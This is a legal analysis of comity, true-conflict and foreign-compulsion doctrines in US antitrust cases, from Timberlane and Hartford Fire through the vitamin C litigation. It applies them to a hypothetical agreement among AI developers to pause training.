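The best-known test for comity in antitrust cases comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976). Timberlane, an Oregon partnership, wanted Honduran lumber for its American customers and bought an interest in a failed mill there. Bank of America, which also financed competing mills, held another claim on the property. According to Timberlane, the bank refused to sell it that claim and instead passed the claim to people who used Honduran courts, guards and troops to shut the mill down. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he saw no direct and substantial effect on US trade.

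Judge Choy, writing for the appeals court, thought a test based only on effects was incomplete because it left out the interests of other countries. He replaced it with three questions: whether the conduct affected US foreign trade or the defendants intended it to, whether the harm was serious enough to violate the Sherman Act, and whether US law should apply as a matter of comity and fairness. To answer the last question, a judge had to weigh seven considerations, including any conflict with foreign law, the nationality of the parties, and the relative size of the effects in the United States and elsewhere. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to do this.

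The Ninth Circuit ruled against Timberlane again in *Timberlane Lumber Company v. Bank of America* (1984), finding that only two of the seven considerations favoured hearing the case, both slightly. Nearly all the conduct had taken place in Honduras, and Honduran lumber made up less than a tenth of one per cent of US lumber imports. Honduran law allowed competitors to divide markets or restrict output but had not required the bank to do anything. The court still treated an American antitrust judgment as a significant conflict with that policy.

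A training pause would be a harder case for defendants under the same test. American customers buy a large share of the services that advanced models provide, and developers who agreed to a worldwide limit could hardly claim they did not foresee its effect on those customers.

### The ten factors

The Third Circuit largely agreed with *Timberlane* but drew up a longer list. In plain words, a judge should consider:

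1. how far US law conflicts with the other country's law or policy;
2. the nationality of the parties;
3. how important the conduct in the United States was compared with the conduct abroad;
4. whether the plaintiff could get a remedy abroad, and whether a case is already pending there;
5. whether the defendants meant to harm or affect American commerce, and whether they could have foreseen the effect;
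6. how a US judgment might affect foreign relations;
7. whether a US order would force a party to break the law somewhere, or leave it facing contradictory demands;
8. whether the court could make its order effective;
9. whether the United States would accept a similar order from a foreign court;
10. whether a treaty with the countries concerned deals with the matter.

Judge Weis did not say how much weight each factor should carry. He said the answer could differ from country to country. He would not let the plaintiff treat Congoleum's foreign patents as a single group, because each government had its own laws and policies. A judge who applied this approach to a pause would have to weigh China's interests separately from those of France or Germany.

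Judge Adams agreed with the result but objected to the method. He thought a court with jurisdiction over an antitrust claim must exercise it, and should consider foreign interests either when deciding whether it has jurisdiction or when choosing a remedy. He thought damages alone would not interfere with foreign patent policy, but an injunction might. The difference between these remedies could also matter in a pause. If a US court ordered a Chinese developer to resume training that its regulator had forbidden, the developer could not obey both. It could pay damages and still comply with the regulator, though this would be expensive.

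### An airline and two sets of courts

The D.C. Circuit made the sharpest attack on balancing in *Laker Airways Ltd. v. Sabena, Belgian World Airlines* (1984). Laker, a British airline, started flying between London and New York in 1977 at about a third of its competitors' fares, and collapsed in 1982. Its liquidator sued American, British and continental European airlines in Washington, alleging that they had set predatory fares to drive Laker out of business and pressed its lenders to withdraw a rescue.

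The British airlines asked the English courts to stop the American case. In June 1983 the British government used a statute designed to resist foreign trade regulation to order companies doing business in Britain, apart from certain American airlines, not to comply with US antitrust measures in the dispute. A month later the Court of Appeal in London ruled that Laker must drop its claims against the two British airlines. By then the American trial judge had forbidden the other defendants to seek similar protection abroad. KLM and Sabena, the Dutch and Belgian airlines, appealed against that ban, citing comity.

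They lost, and Judge Wilkey wrote that comity did not oblige an American court to give way to foreign proceedings whose sole purpose was to end the American case. He also rejected the idea that judges could resolve such conflicts by weighing national interests. In his view, judges can list the interests on each side, but they have no neutral way to compare them, and they have a duty to apply their own country's statutes. Courts that tried to balance interests usually favored their own law, so he doubted that balancing did much for international relations. He thought the governments would have to reach a political compromise.

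### The London reinsurers

The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Insurance companies buy reinsurance to cover their own losses, and many American insurers bought it in London. Nineteen states alleged that American insurers and London reinsurers had agreed to withhold reinsurance from the American market unless standard policies there changed in the insurers' favour. The states said that some environmental cover disappeared as a result.

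The case had already shown how unpredictable balancing could be. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, whose author worked on the case as a Supreme Court clerk, recounts that Judge William Schwarzer in California applied the *Timberlane* factors and dismissed the claims because of the conflict with English law and policy. The Ninth Circuit applied the same factors and reinstated the claims, finding that only British policy favoured dismissal.

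Britain supported the reinsurers in the Supreme Court, arguing that Parliament had created a comprehensive system for regulating the London reinsurance market and that their conduct was entirely consistent with British law and policy. Canada also supported them but rejected balancing, because it thought the law of the place where the conduct occurred should always prevail. The US government endorsed *Timberlane*'s general approach but defined conflict narrowly. It said a conflict existed only if the foreign government had directed the conduct or if the defendants would have frustrated its clear policies by refusing to engage in it.

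Five justices ruled against the reinsurers on this point. Justice Souter wrote that no conflict exists if a company subject to two countries' laws can comply with both. British law allowed the reinsurers to make their agreement but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both countries by not making it. Britain's strong policy of permitting or encouraging such conduct made no difference. Souter did not decide whether a court may ever decline an antitrust case because of comity, since the reinsurers had not shown what lower courts now call a true conflict.

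*Hartford Fire* removed the main basis for the 1984 *Timberlane* decision, in which the judges treated a permissive foreign law as a serious conflict. Under *Hartford Fire*, a comity argument would also fail for a European developer whose government had merely welcomed a pause. Even a binding order to stop training may not be enough because, as with the compulsion defence, the developer could obey it without any agreement with its competitors.

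### Justice Scalia's dissent and *Empagran*

Justice Scalia and three colleagues would have dismissed the claims against the reinsurers. He asked, as a matter of interpretation, whether Congress had meant the Sherman Act to cover this conduct. He relied on a rule from 1804 that courts should not read a statute to violate international law if another reading is possible. He took the requirements of international law from the American Law Institute's 1987 Restatement, an earlier edition of the summary cited for the compulsion defence. According to that edition, international law itself barred a state from applying its law unreasonably, and judges had to assess reasonableness using factors much like those in *Timberlane*.

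Scalia thought the factors clearly favoured Britain. The defendants were British, they had acted mainly in Britain, and Congress had exempted much of the insurance business from antitrust law, so the American interest was slight. But as Transnational Litigation Blog points out, he quoted only parts of two factors. He included the place of the conduct but not the place of its effects, and a state's links with the company it regulates but not its links with the people it wants to protect. These omissions weaken his conclusion about the reinsurers, though he could still have been right to ask what Congress intended.

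The Supreme Court cited that part of the dissent with approval in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the case about foreign buyers of vitamins. The Court assumed that Congress takes account of other countries' legitimate interests when it writes American laws, and it ruled against the foreign buyers partly for that reason.

The Court did not adopt Scalia's balancing, however. When the buyers in *Empagran* suggested that judges could deal with comity case by case, the Court called this "too complex to prove workable". It also said that applying US antitrust law to foreign conduct is reasonable when the aim is to redress antitrust injury in the United States. An American subscriber who sued over a pause would be seeking that kind of redress. Scalia gave up case-by-case balancing a year later, calling it "a recipe for endless litigation and confusion".

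### Declining a case or reading a statute

These opinions contain two different ideas of comity. Under comity abstention, a court has jurisdiction over a claim but chooses not to use it. Under prescriptive comity, the court presumes that Congress did not mean its statute to cover certain foreign conduct. Either can lead to dismissal, but under prescriptive comity the defendants have not broken US law.

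Abstention is a discretionary decision, usually made first by the trial judge, and appeals courts normally overturn it only if the judge abused that discretion. But the meaning of a statute is a question of law, so an appeals court decides it afresh, and its answer binds trial judges in later cases. The Second Circuit reviews comity abstention so strictly that the two standards are almost the same in practice. Congress could amend the Sherman Act if it disliked a court's reading of it.

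Dodge, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argued in *Vitamin C and Comity* (2016) that courts had blurred the two ideas. He wrote that abstention properly means deferring to a foreign court, and that most federal appeals courts that recognise it require a parallel case to be pending abroad. If no lawsuit over a pause were pending in China or Europe, a developer could not use abstention in those US courts and would have to argue about what Congress intended.

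The choice of theory also matters when a conspiracy has members from several countries. A judge who abstains can dismiss the claims against a Chinese developer and keep those against its American partners. *Timberlane* is compatible with this, since Judge Choy saw grounds for concern about "at least a few of the defendants", the Hondurans and a Canadian.

Prescriptive comity makes such a split harder to explain. Section 1 covers "every contract" in restraint of trade, and the same contract would have to fall within the statute for one signatory and outside it for another. A court could answer that it is interpreting whether the statute reaches each company's conduct, and that the companies acted in different places under different laws. When the Second Circuit dismissed the vitamin C case in 2021, it declined to read the antitrust laws as covering the defendants' conduct "in the circumstances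 presented here". The defendants were all Chinese, so the court did not have to treat members of the same conspiracy differently by nationality.

### Do judges still have to weigh the factors?

Since *Hartford Fire*, a defendant seeking a comity dismissal in an antitrust case has usually had to show a true conflict first. Courts and scholars disagree about what should happen next. The Second Circuit then weighs most of the *Mannington Mills* factors. It reasons that Souter had no occasion to discard them, because he stopped after finding no conflict. In support, it cited a 2001 ruling by a federal trial court in Philadelphia and a 2019 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the court that had attacked balancing in *Laker*. But the 2019 decision was about Chinese banks that refused to hand over records, not the reach of the antitrust laws.

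To decide whether there is a true conflict, the Second Circuit considers what the foreign law requires on its face. It does not consider how severely the foreign government would punish disobedience, because comity concerns respect for the foreign state, not pressure on the company. A developer could therefore fail to prove compulsion and still win on comity.

Critics consider this approach a mistake. The American Law Institute dropped the 1987 balancing test from its Restatement (Fourth) of 2018 after finding that countries' practice did not support case-by-case balancing as a rule of international law. It kept a narrower principle, based on *Empagran*, that courts should interpret US statutes reasonably in light of other countries' interests. Dodge found it hard to see how the balancing test could survive *Hartford Fire* and *Empagran*, and doubted that judges were equipped to weigh foreign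 interests against American ones. Transnational Litigation Blog defends the alternative of handling true conflicts under the compulsion defence, with its tests of severe penalties and good faith.

The critics have the better reading of *Empagran*, because the Court explicitly rejected case-by-case balancing. Supporters of balancing can reply that the case was about losses suffered abroad, and that no foreign law had required the cartel. They can also say that judges need some way to tell a serious foreign policy from one written to protect a local cartel. Until the Supreme Court rules on a true conflict, trial judges in New York have to follow the Second Circuit.

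### When the government brings the case

Judge Choy thought comity called for particular care in private suits, because the executive branch has had no chance to weigh their effect on foreign relations. When the government itself sues, it has presumably decided that enforcement matters more. He noted that the Department of Justice had filed some 248 foreign-trade antitrust cases by May 1973 and had not lost one for lack of jurisdiction over the conduct.

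The Department goes further. It maintains, and repeated in the 2017 guidelines, that it considers comity before it brings a case and that courts should not second-guess the result. Judges have sometimes considered comity anyway. In *United States v. Nippon Paper* (1997), prosecutors charged a Japanese maker of fax paper with fixing American prices at meetings in Japan. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, considered the company's comity argument and rejected it because price fixing was illegal in both countries.

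The Department's position fits abstention better than prescriptive comity. A judge can reasonably consider who is suing when deciding whether to decline a case. But if Congress never meant section 1 to cover a Chinese developer's conduct, that conduct is lawful even when the Department sues. The argument for deference also gives little support to state attorneys general, because they do not conduct foreign policy. The plaintiffs in *Hartford Fire* were states, and the Supreme Court treated their claims like any others.

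### The law in San Francisco

*Buist* is pending in a court that must follow the Ninth Circuit, where *Timberlane* still applies in a reduced form. In *Metro Industries v. Sammi* (1996), a case about Korean kitchenware, the Ninth Circuit accepted that *Hartford Fire* had overruled its 1984 view that a foreign government's encouragement amounts to a conflict, but said that *Timberlane*'s seven considerations remained good law.

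The Ninth Circuit has also been more willing to abstain than most courts. Dodge singles out *Mujica v. AirScan* (2014), where the court applied a broad version of the doctrine that he thinks conflicts with its own precedents and the Supreme Court's. *Mujica* was not an antitrust case, but a foreign developer could cite it to argue for dismissal even if nobody has sued abroad.

The Ninth Circuit had borrowed the *Timberlane* test for trademark disputes, but in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) the Supreme Court replaced such tests with a general rule about which conduct must take place in the United States. Although the ruling did not address the Sherman Act, it is further evidence that the Court dislikes deciding a statute's reach case by case.

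In *D'Augusta v. American Petroleum Institute* (2024), the Ninth Circuit threw out a suit by petrol buyers who said that American oil producers had conspired to have President Trump negotiate production cuts with Russia and Saudi Arabia. The judges relied on the act of state doctrine and on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain decisions to Congress and the President, and did not need to weigh comity factors. Companies taking part in a pause that the President had negotiated would probably cite *D'Augusta* before *Timberlane*.

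Comity is of very little help to the four American defendants in *Buist*. It would become important if the plaintiffs added a foreign developer as a defendant, but that developer would first have to identify a law that required it to join the agreement.

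## What happened in the vitamin C litigation?

Four Chinese manufacturers of vitamin C did not dispute that they had fixed prices and restricted output, but they argued that Chinese law required them to. The two sides fought for sixteen years, mainly over whether that was true. A jury decided that it was not, but the federal appeals court in New York twice ordered the case dismissed.

On 26 January 2005, American buyers of bulk vitamin C sued Hebei Welcome, Jiangsu Jiangshan, Northeast and Weisheng in a federal court in Brooklyn. The lead plaintiffs were Animal Science Products and The Ranis Company. The buyers alleged that the four companies had run a cartel since December 2001, in breach of section 1, and asked for treble damages.

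### From export quotas to a seal

The fullest account of the Chinese rules comes from the trial judge, Cogan (2011), in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*. China's manufacturers had much lower costs than their foreign competitors, but they undercut one another so often that prices kept collapsing. In November 1997 the Ministry and the state drug regulator issued a notice that tightly controlled exports. Exporters needed a licence, and the Ministry set quotas for the industry and for each company.

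Every exporter also had to join the vitamin C subcommittee of the national chamber of commerce for companies that trade in medicines and health products abroad (the Chamber). The subcommittee set a minimum export price. A company that sold below that price could lose part of its quota, or its right to export altogether.

The Chamber was more than a trade association. The Chinese government staffed the country's export chambers with its own personnel when it created them, and the Ministry oversaw the Chamber's budget, salaries and choice of leaders. Cogan accepted that the Chamber held some delegated government power.

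The 1997 rules did not stop the price wars. Between May 2000 and December 2001 the export price fell below $2.80 a kilogram. By then the four manufacturers had captured about 60 per cent of the world market, and by 2002 China supplied more than 80 per cent of US imports. The European Union was considering an anti-dumping case, which could lead to duties on goods that foreign companies sold too cheaply. In November 2001 the four manufacturers voted by a show of hands to raise the price to $3 from January, and they capped their total exports for 2002 at 35,500 tons. The Chamber announced on its website that they had done this "without any government intervention".

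China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and the Ministry abolished the 1997 notice the following March. Its replacement took effect on 1 May 2002 and introduced a system called "price verification and chop" (a chop is an official seal). Exporters sent each contract to the Chamber, which stamped it if the price was at least the minimum that the industry had negotiated. Customs officers were supposed to stop any shipment whose contract had no chop. The system covered 30 categories of goods and lasted until May 2008.

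Two other changes became important in court. Under a new charter of June 2002, members could leave the subcommittee at any time, and a later order required the Chamber to treat non-members' contracts the same way as members'. The 2002 notice also allowed customs and the Chamber to suspend the price review if the world market changed drastically and the subcommittee's members approved.

### What the manufacturers did under the new rules

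According to the companies, the minimum price for a chop was $3.35 a kilogram from May 2002. They often tried to agree on a higher price, with mixed success. At a meeting in November 2002 they could not agree on one, and each company remained free to quote its own. In the spring of 2003 the market price rose to around $15 and then dropped quickly. The manufacturers agreed in June on a floor of $9.20 to slow the fall, but within a few weeks all of them were quoting less. They cancelled the floor in July, and nobody was punished.

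The closest parallel to a training pause came in 2004, when the four manufacturers agreed to stop production together that June. On 12 May Weisheng pulled out. It had started a trial run of a new 15,000-ton production line four days earlier and offered to stop only an old one. The other three made a new plan, though an executive at Jiangsu Jiangshan doubted that Weisheng would join it. In mid-June Weisheng itself proposed a stoppage. Another Jiangsu Jiangshan executive reported at the time that it did so because its production line had problems.

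Employees of the manufacturers later testified that the Chamber had penalised Weisheng and forced it to agree. Cogan did not believe them, because no document from the time supported their story. One of them also admitted that the original agreement contained no clear penalties and that the Chamber had never considered what to do about a company that disobeyed.

### Two trial judges and a jury

The manufacturers asked the court to dismiss the case on the grounds of compulsion, act of state and comity. The Ministry filed a brief supporting them, the first time the Chinese government had appeared in a US court. Its lawyers said the government insisted that the industry agree on prices and quantities but did not choose them itself.

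Judge Trager refused to dismiss the case in November 2008. He gave the Ministry's account substantial weight, but the purchasers had produced documents suggesting that the agreements were voluntary. He was also concerned that the companies might have asked for the rules and the government might merely have approved them. He wanted to see more evidence before deciding.

Trager died in January 2011 and Cogan took over. That September he rejected all three defences, writing that Chinese law had not compelled the companies to break American law. He relied first on the suspension clause, which he read as letting the manufacturers switch off the price review whenever they chose. He considered that enough to decide the motion, but he gave further reasons:

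- No rule required the companies to reach an agreement in the first place, and no rule set a penalty for failing to reach one.
- A company that left the subcommittee could still export.
- The chop depended on price, so it could not have forced anyone to restrict output.
- If the government would have intervened at all, it would probably have done so only to prevent sales below cost or prices low enough to provoke an anti-dumping case.

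Cogan also doubted that the companies had been compelled because the cartel was so profitable, and he thought a government has no need to compel companies to do what makes them the most money. He distinguished between forcing companies to form a cartel and enforcing the bargain they had made. Members of a cartel always have a reason to cheat, so they may welcome official enforcement even if they joined willingly. On this reasoning, a government would not have compelled anyone to enter a training pause merely by monitoring it.

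Jiangsu Jiangshan settled for $10.5 million before the trial. Weisheng settled for $22.5 million and Northeast for $500,000 just before the jury began deliberating. That left Hebei Welcome and its parent, North China Pharmaceutical Group. On 14 March 2013 the jury found them liable for $54.1 million. According to Animal Science Products' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022), the jury also found, in answer to a separate question, that the companies had failed to prove that the Chinese government "actually compelled" their conduct.

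The court trebled the damages, adjusted them for the settlements and legal fees, and entered a judgment of $147,831,471 plus interest. It also permanently barred the two companies from further violations. That November, Cogan refused to overturn the verdict and stood by his reading of Chinese law.

### The first reversal

The two companies appealed and won. In the Second Circuit's *In Re* (2016), Judge Hall held that an American court must accept a foreign government's formal explanation of its own law if the explanation is reasonable. The purchasers had argued that the 2002 notice did not explicitly order anyone to fix prices. Hall thought this depended on how much weight the Ministry's account deserved, and because he accepted that account, he found a true conflict between the two countries' laws. He then weighed the other comity factors and concluded that the trial court should have declined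 to hear the case. Because he thought the case should have ended in 2008, he did not consider the trial or the jury's finding on compulsion.

In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that US courts should give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law but need not treat it as conclusive.

### Why a true conflict is not the same as compulsion

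The Second Circuit ordered dismissal again in August 2021, by two votes to one. Judge Nardini wrote the opinion and Judge Cabranes joined it. Judge Wesley, who had also sat on the 2016 panel, dissented.

Cogan had treated compulsion and true conflict as practically the same question, reasoning that if China had not compelled the cartel, the two countries' laws did not conflict. Nardini separated the two questions and decided whether there was a true conflict by looking only at what Chinese law required on its face. He considered the penalty for disobedience irrelevant, because comity is owed to the foreign state and the Supreme Court had not mentioned penalties in *Hartford Fire*.

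On this view, most of the evidence that had persuaded Cogan (the patchy enforcement, the mild sanctions and the companies' own interest in high prices) was "largely beside the point".

Compulsion excuses only what a foreign government forced a company to do. A true conflict can exist even if the government leaves the company some choice, as long as the company cannot carry out its duty without breaking US law. For example, if China ordered a manufacturer to agree on a price with its competitors but let them choose the price, the manufacturer would violate section 1 whatever price they chose. But compulsion can end a case by itself, while a true conflict only lets the court weigh the other comity factors.

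Nardini then had to find a Chinese rule that required price fixing. Under the 2002 notice, the Chamber had to report "industry-wide negotiated prices" to customs, and it had assigned the subcommittee to coordinate exports. From this he inferred that the manufacturers had to negotiate prices. He conceded that the chop seemed to enforce only the minimum price, but concluded that the companies also had a duty to coordinate the higher prices they actually charged.

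The defendants' right to resign from the subcommittee did not change his mind. They were China's only vitamin C manufacturers, he wrote, and China expected the industry to negotiate whether or not they were members. Citing the Eagles' song "Hotel California", he said that they would still have a duty to coordinate if they left the subcommittee.

### How the majority weighed the other factors

Nardini condensed the remaining *Mannington Mills* factors and left out the one about treaties, which he considered irrelevant.

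| Consideration | What the majority found | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality and place of conduct | The defendants were Chinese and made their agreements in China | Favoured dismissal |
| Enforcement and other remedies | China might not tolerate enforcement of the judgment; no related case was pending abroad, but the US government could go to the World Trade Organization | Little weight either way |
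| Harm to American commerce | The harm to American buyers was foreseeable, even if the companies did not specifically intend it | Weighed against dismissal |
| Reciprocity | The United States would expect a Chinese court to excuse an American exporter that had obeyed a US order to fix prices | Strongly favoured dismissal |
| Foreign relations | China had protested for years and the State Department had expressed no view | Favoured dismissal |

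The reciprocity argument adds less than the majority thought. It holds only if Chinese law required the cartel, which was the point in dispute. Nardini also acknowledged that nobody had given him an example of the US government ordering its own exporters to fix prices.

His treatment of foreign relations is open to a similar objection. The Solicitor General, who represents the US government before the Supreme Court, had criticised the 2016 ruling there for giving too little weight to American victims and too much to China's objections. Nardini discounted this because the State Department's Legal Adviser normally speaks for the government on how a case would affect foreign relations. But the purchasers pointed out that the appeals court had never asked the executive branch for its views after the case returned. The State Department's silence was therefore weak evidence that the government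 did not mind a dismissal.

The majority left the compulsion defence undecided, so no appeals court has said whether Cogan and the jury were right about compulsion. In a footnote, Nardini wrote that the judges might be inclined to think China had compelled at least part of the cartel. But to rule on the defence, they would have had to predict the penalties for disobedience and decide whether the companies had acted in bad faith by never asking the Chinese authorities to bring the export rules into line with US law.

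### Judge Wesley's dissent

Wesley thought the companies could have obeyed both countries in either of two ways. They could have resigned from the subcommittee and set their own prices at or above the minimum. Section 1 forbids agreements, and a company has not agreed to anything with its competitors if it independently charges at least $3.35 because customs requires it. Wesley compared this to *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that landlords do not form a conspiracy merely by obeying the same rent-control law.

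Alternatively, they could have stayed in the subcommittee without colluding on any price above the minimum. Wesley quoted Wang Qi, an executive at Jiangsu Jiangshan, who testified that his company was free to set prices above $3.35 and that nobody outside it had ordered it to charge more.

Even if China had required the companies to agree on a minimum price, Wesley would not have excused a cartel that charged more. He argued that because the comity factors refer to the *degree* of conflict with foreign law, a court should compare what the foreign state required with what the companies actually did. According to the Ministry, China wanted to manage its transition from a state-controlled economy and avoid anti-dumping penalties. A court could respect those aims by excusing only the minimum price.

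He would have upheld the whole judgment. If Chinese law did require the minimum price, he would instead have sent the case back for the trial court to calculate damages only on prices above it. Suppose the minimum was $3.35 a kilogram, competition would have brought the price down to $3, and the cartel charged $6. The overcharge would be $3, but 35 cents of it would come from China's minimum, so the companies would be liable for $2.65 a kilogram before trebling. The calculation might not have required much new work, because the purchasers' expert had already assumed that China would rigidly enforce a $3.35 minimum.

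### Which reading fits the evidence?

The majority has a plausible case on the minimum price. An industry cannot report a negotiated price unless somebody negotiates it, and minutes from 2003 and 2004 suggest that exporters treated the minimum as fixed. Resignation, Wesley's first route, might have worked for one manufacturer, but its rivals would then have set its minimum price. If all four manufacturers had resigned, the system would have lost the companies best placed to set a price. The subcommittee's secretary general, Qiao Haili, said in an affidavit that, in practice, no manufacturer could stop taking part. Wesley answered that practical difficulty is not a legal duty, which is hard to dispute if the test is what Chinese law required on its face.

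The evidence for a duty to coordinate prices above the minimum is much weaker. In 2003 the Chamber told its members that the agreed prices "are the minimum prices" and that it set no upper limit. The "negotiated prices" in the 2002 notice therefore seem to be those minimum prices. The Ministry's lawyer told Cogan that the companies decided their profit margins and that the Ministry "really didn't care" what they were. Nothing happened to the manufacturers when they failed to agree in November 2002 or when they ignored the $9.20 floor the following year.

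Nardini was right that a law can be binding even if officials do not enforce it. But a court that disregards enforcement needs a clear text, and the texts he relied on fit a duty to observe a minimum price at least as well as a duty to fix prices. They give even less support to the claim that China required the 2004 shutdown, because the 2002 notice does not mention production limits. The Ministry asserted in 2009 that exporters had to coordinate their production volumes, but it cited no specific rule.

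Qiao's 2003 memo to the Ministry can be read in two ways. In it, he asked for legislation to clarify the chambers' legal status and worried that without it "only honest fellows will follow" their rules. Nardini took this as a sign that Qiao knew the Ministry expected him to make the companies comply. Animal Science Products quoted another passage, in which Qiao complained that the industry's rules lacked a legal basis, which is hard to reconcile with a binding duty to follow them.

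Even the minimum price may not have been strictly enforced. The purchasers told the Supreme Court that almost all the manufacturers' exports to the United States had left without a chop, and that Qiao had admitted no company was ever punished for charging less than $3.35. Cogan found that the companies had often sold below the minimum in 2005 and 2006. Under the majority's approach, none of this could rule out a true conflict.

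### Criticism, defence and another petition

Some scholars objected more to the ten-factor test than to the reading of Chinese law. In a brief that Wesley cited, professors of international litigation had told the Supreme Court that it had already rejected the test as unworkable. Wesley did not need to decide whether they were right, because he found no true conflict.

The purchasers asked the Second Circuit to reconsider, and it refused in October 2021. In March 2022 they petitioned the Supreme Court to review the case-by-case balancing of factors and the rule that a court should take foreign law at face value. They quoted the legal scholar Mark Jia, who has written that authoritarian states often publish laws they do not enforce, and that commands without legal form can still bind people. They argued that if a US court looks only at the published text, a foreign government could shield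 its companies with an order it never expected them to follow. The Supreme Court has not decided either question.

The companies' position has also had some support. In 2010, in a similar suit against Chinese exporters of magnesite, a trial judge in New Jersey held that the only relevant question was whether the exporters had to obey the minimum price. In the judge's view, a company that helps write a rule is still bound by it. Cogan disagreed, and an appeals court later set the New Jersey ruling aside on other grounds.

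Spencer Weber Waller, who wrote a treatise on antitrust and American business abroad, has suggested that courts might be more lenient towards companies that use power a foreign government has delegated to them. But he reads *Hartford Fire* as allowing defendants to rely on a conflict between national policies only if it amounts to outright compulsion. That reading is closer to Cogan's position than to Nardini's.

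The best argument for the majority's approach is that a judge in Brooklyn can read a Chinese regulation in translation but is poorly placed to predict how officials in Beijing would have treated a company that ignored it. But if courts avoid that inquiry, a foreign rule may defeat an American claim even if nobody enforced it.

### When the government orders less than the companies agree

Suppose a Chinese regulator forbids training runs above 10^26 computing operations for twelve months. A Chinese developer then agrees with its American and European rivals that all of them will stop at 10^25, a tenth of that level. The developer has gone further than its government required, as the vitamin C manufacturers did when they tried to hold the price at $9.20.

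Under Cogan's reasoning, the developer has no compulsion defence for the range between the two limits. Wesley would reach the same result under comity, because the developer could have obeyed its regulator without agreeing to anything stricter.

Under Nardini's approach, the result would depend on the order's wording. If the regulator had told each developer to stay below 10^26, the developers could have complied separately and there would be no true conflict. If it had told them to agree on a common limit no higher than 10^26, the duty to negotiate would itself conflict with section 1. The stricter figure might then count as a choice the regulator had left to them.

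The two doctrines therefore favour different kinds of orders. An order with exact terms helps a developer prove compulsion, but leaves it open to liability if it agrees to more than the order requires. An order to coordinate that leaves the details open could be enough to establish a true conflict in New York, but would be weak evidence that the government compelled any particular limit.

If a court adopted Wesley's fallback, it would also have to separate the harm the order caused from the harm the agreement caused. The Chinese developer could not have trained models above 10^26 in any case, so its customers could claim only for the better models it would have trained between the two limits. The order did not bind the American developer, which might have trained far above 10^26 if it had not signed, so its customers could attribute the whole delay to the agreement. Since each conspirator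 is liable for the entire loss, the Chinese developer could owe damages for American models that its own regulator had never restricted.

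## How does a US court decide what a foreign law requires?

A foreign developer that pleads compulsion or a true conflict is making a claim about its own country's law, and an American judge has to decide whether the claim is right. The judge may not read the language the law is written in, and the foreign government may have its own reasons for describing the law in a particular way.

Before 1966, federal courts treated foreign law as a fact. A company that relied on it had to plead and prove it under the rules of evidence. An appeals court looked only at the trial record and usually accepted the trial court's finding. Rule 44.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure made foreign law a question of law. The judge may now consider any relevant material, even if neither party submitted it or the rules of evidence would exclude it, and an appeals court decides the question afresh. In practice,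 as the Department of Justice explained in a 2018 brief, judges draw on statutes, administrative documents, court decisions, academic writing and expert testimony. An almost identical rule covers criminal cases, so a court would use the same method if prosecutors charged the participants in a pause.

The judge therefore decides what a foreign law means, though a jury can decide related facts, such as whether an official made a threat. In the vitamin C case, Judge Cogan interpreted the Chinese rules himself and left the jury to decide whether the government had in fact compelled the cartel. On appeal, the Second Circuit did not have to defer to his interpretation.

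### When the foreign government explains its own law

Rule 44.1 does not specify how much weight a judge should give a foreign government's account of its own law, and the federal appeals courts disagreed. In 1992 the Seventh Circuit adopted the French government's reading of French law, but only after considering what France had said in other contexts. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit declined to adopt Iran's account of its law because the affidavits of Iran's own experts did not support it. In 2003, in a prosecution of lobster importers, the Eleventh Circuit relied on Honduras's original account of its law even though the Honduran government had since changed its position.

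The Second Circuit took the opposite view in its 2016 vitamin C ruling, which made a foreign government's official explanation of its own law binding if it was reasonable. The court added that Cogan's thorough treatment of the evidence would have been entirely appropriate if China had not taken part in the case. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote that the Ninth Circuit, where *Buist* is pending, takes the same view as the Second (Clarke (2018), in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co*).

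The purchasers asked the Supreme Court to review the 2016 decision, and the justices agreed to hear only the question about deference (docket in SCOTUSblog, *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*). They heard argument on 24 April 2018 (transcript in U.S. Supreme Court, *Animal Science Products, Inc., et al. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd*, 2018).

The purchasers' lawyer, Michael Gottlieb, said American judges had interpreted foreign law for two centuries and should not hand over the task just because it was difficult. He argued that a judge who found a foreign government's statement unclear, incomplete or inconsistent had to be free to consult other sources. Justice Gorsuch replied that US courts already let federal agencies settle the meaning of some American statutes, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, and asked why a foreign agency should get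 less deference. The Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024, so that comparison would now give a foreign government little support.

The US government supported the purchasers. Its lawyer, Brian Fletcher, argued that judges should always give a foreign government's view respectful consideration, and usually substantial weight, but should never have to ignore other evidence. The Department of Justice acknowledged in its brief that the government had asked for somewhat more deference three decades earlier, in *Matsushita*.

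Carter Phillips, for the Ministry, argued that a foreign government's statement should settle the matter unless it was ambiguous or incredible on its face. In his example, a French court has to apply section 1. The US government explains that American judges use the rule of reason, but the French court answers that the text forbids all restraints of trade. Phillips was right that an outsider can easily misread a legal text. But the French court could reach the correct answer without automatic deference, because the US government could cite more than a century of decisions.

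Justice Kagan asked Phillips whether the courts of China or any other country followed the rule he proposed, and he could not name one that did. Justice Breyer was more worried about the wording of the opinion, because nearly 1,000 federal judges would have to apply it to the laws of some 192 countries.

### The ruling of June 2018

The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co* (2018) that a federal court should give a foreign government's account of its law "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive.

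The Second Circuit had looked only at the Ministry's brief and the sources cited there, although Rule 44.1 allows a judge to use any relevant material. Ginsburg pointed out that a state attorney general's reading of state law does not bind federal courts either. She accepted that the United States should treat other governments as it expects to be treated, but noted that it had not historically asked foreign courts to accept its accounts of American law as binding. She also cited two treaties, one European and one inter-American, under which a government's official answer about its law does not bind the court that asked for it. The United States has joined neither, but she took them as evidence of international practice.

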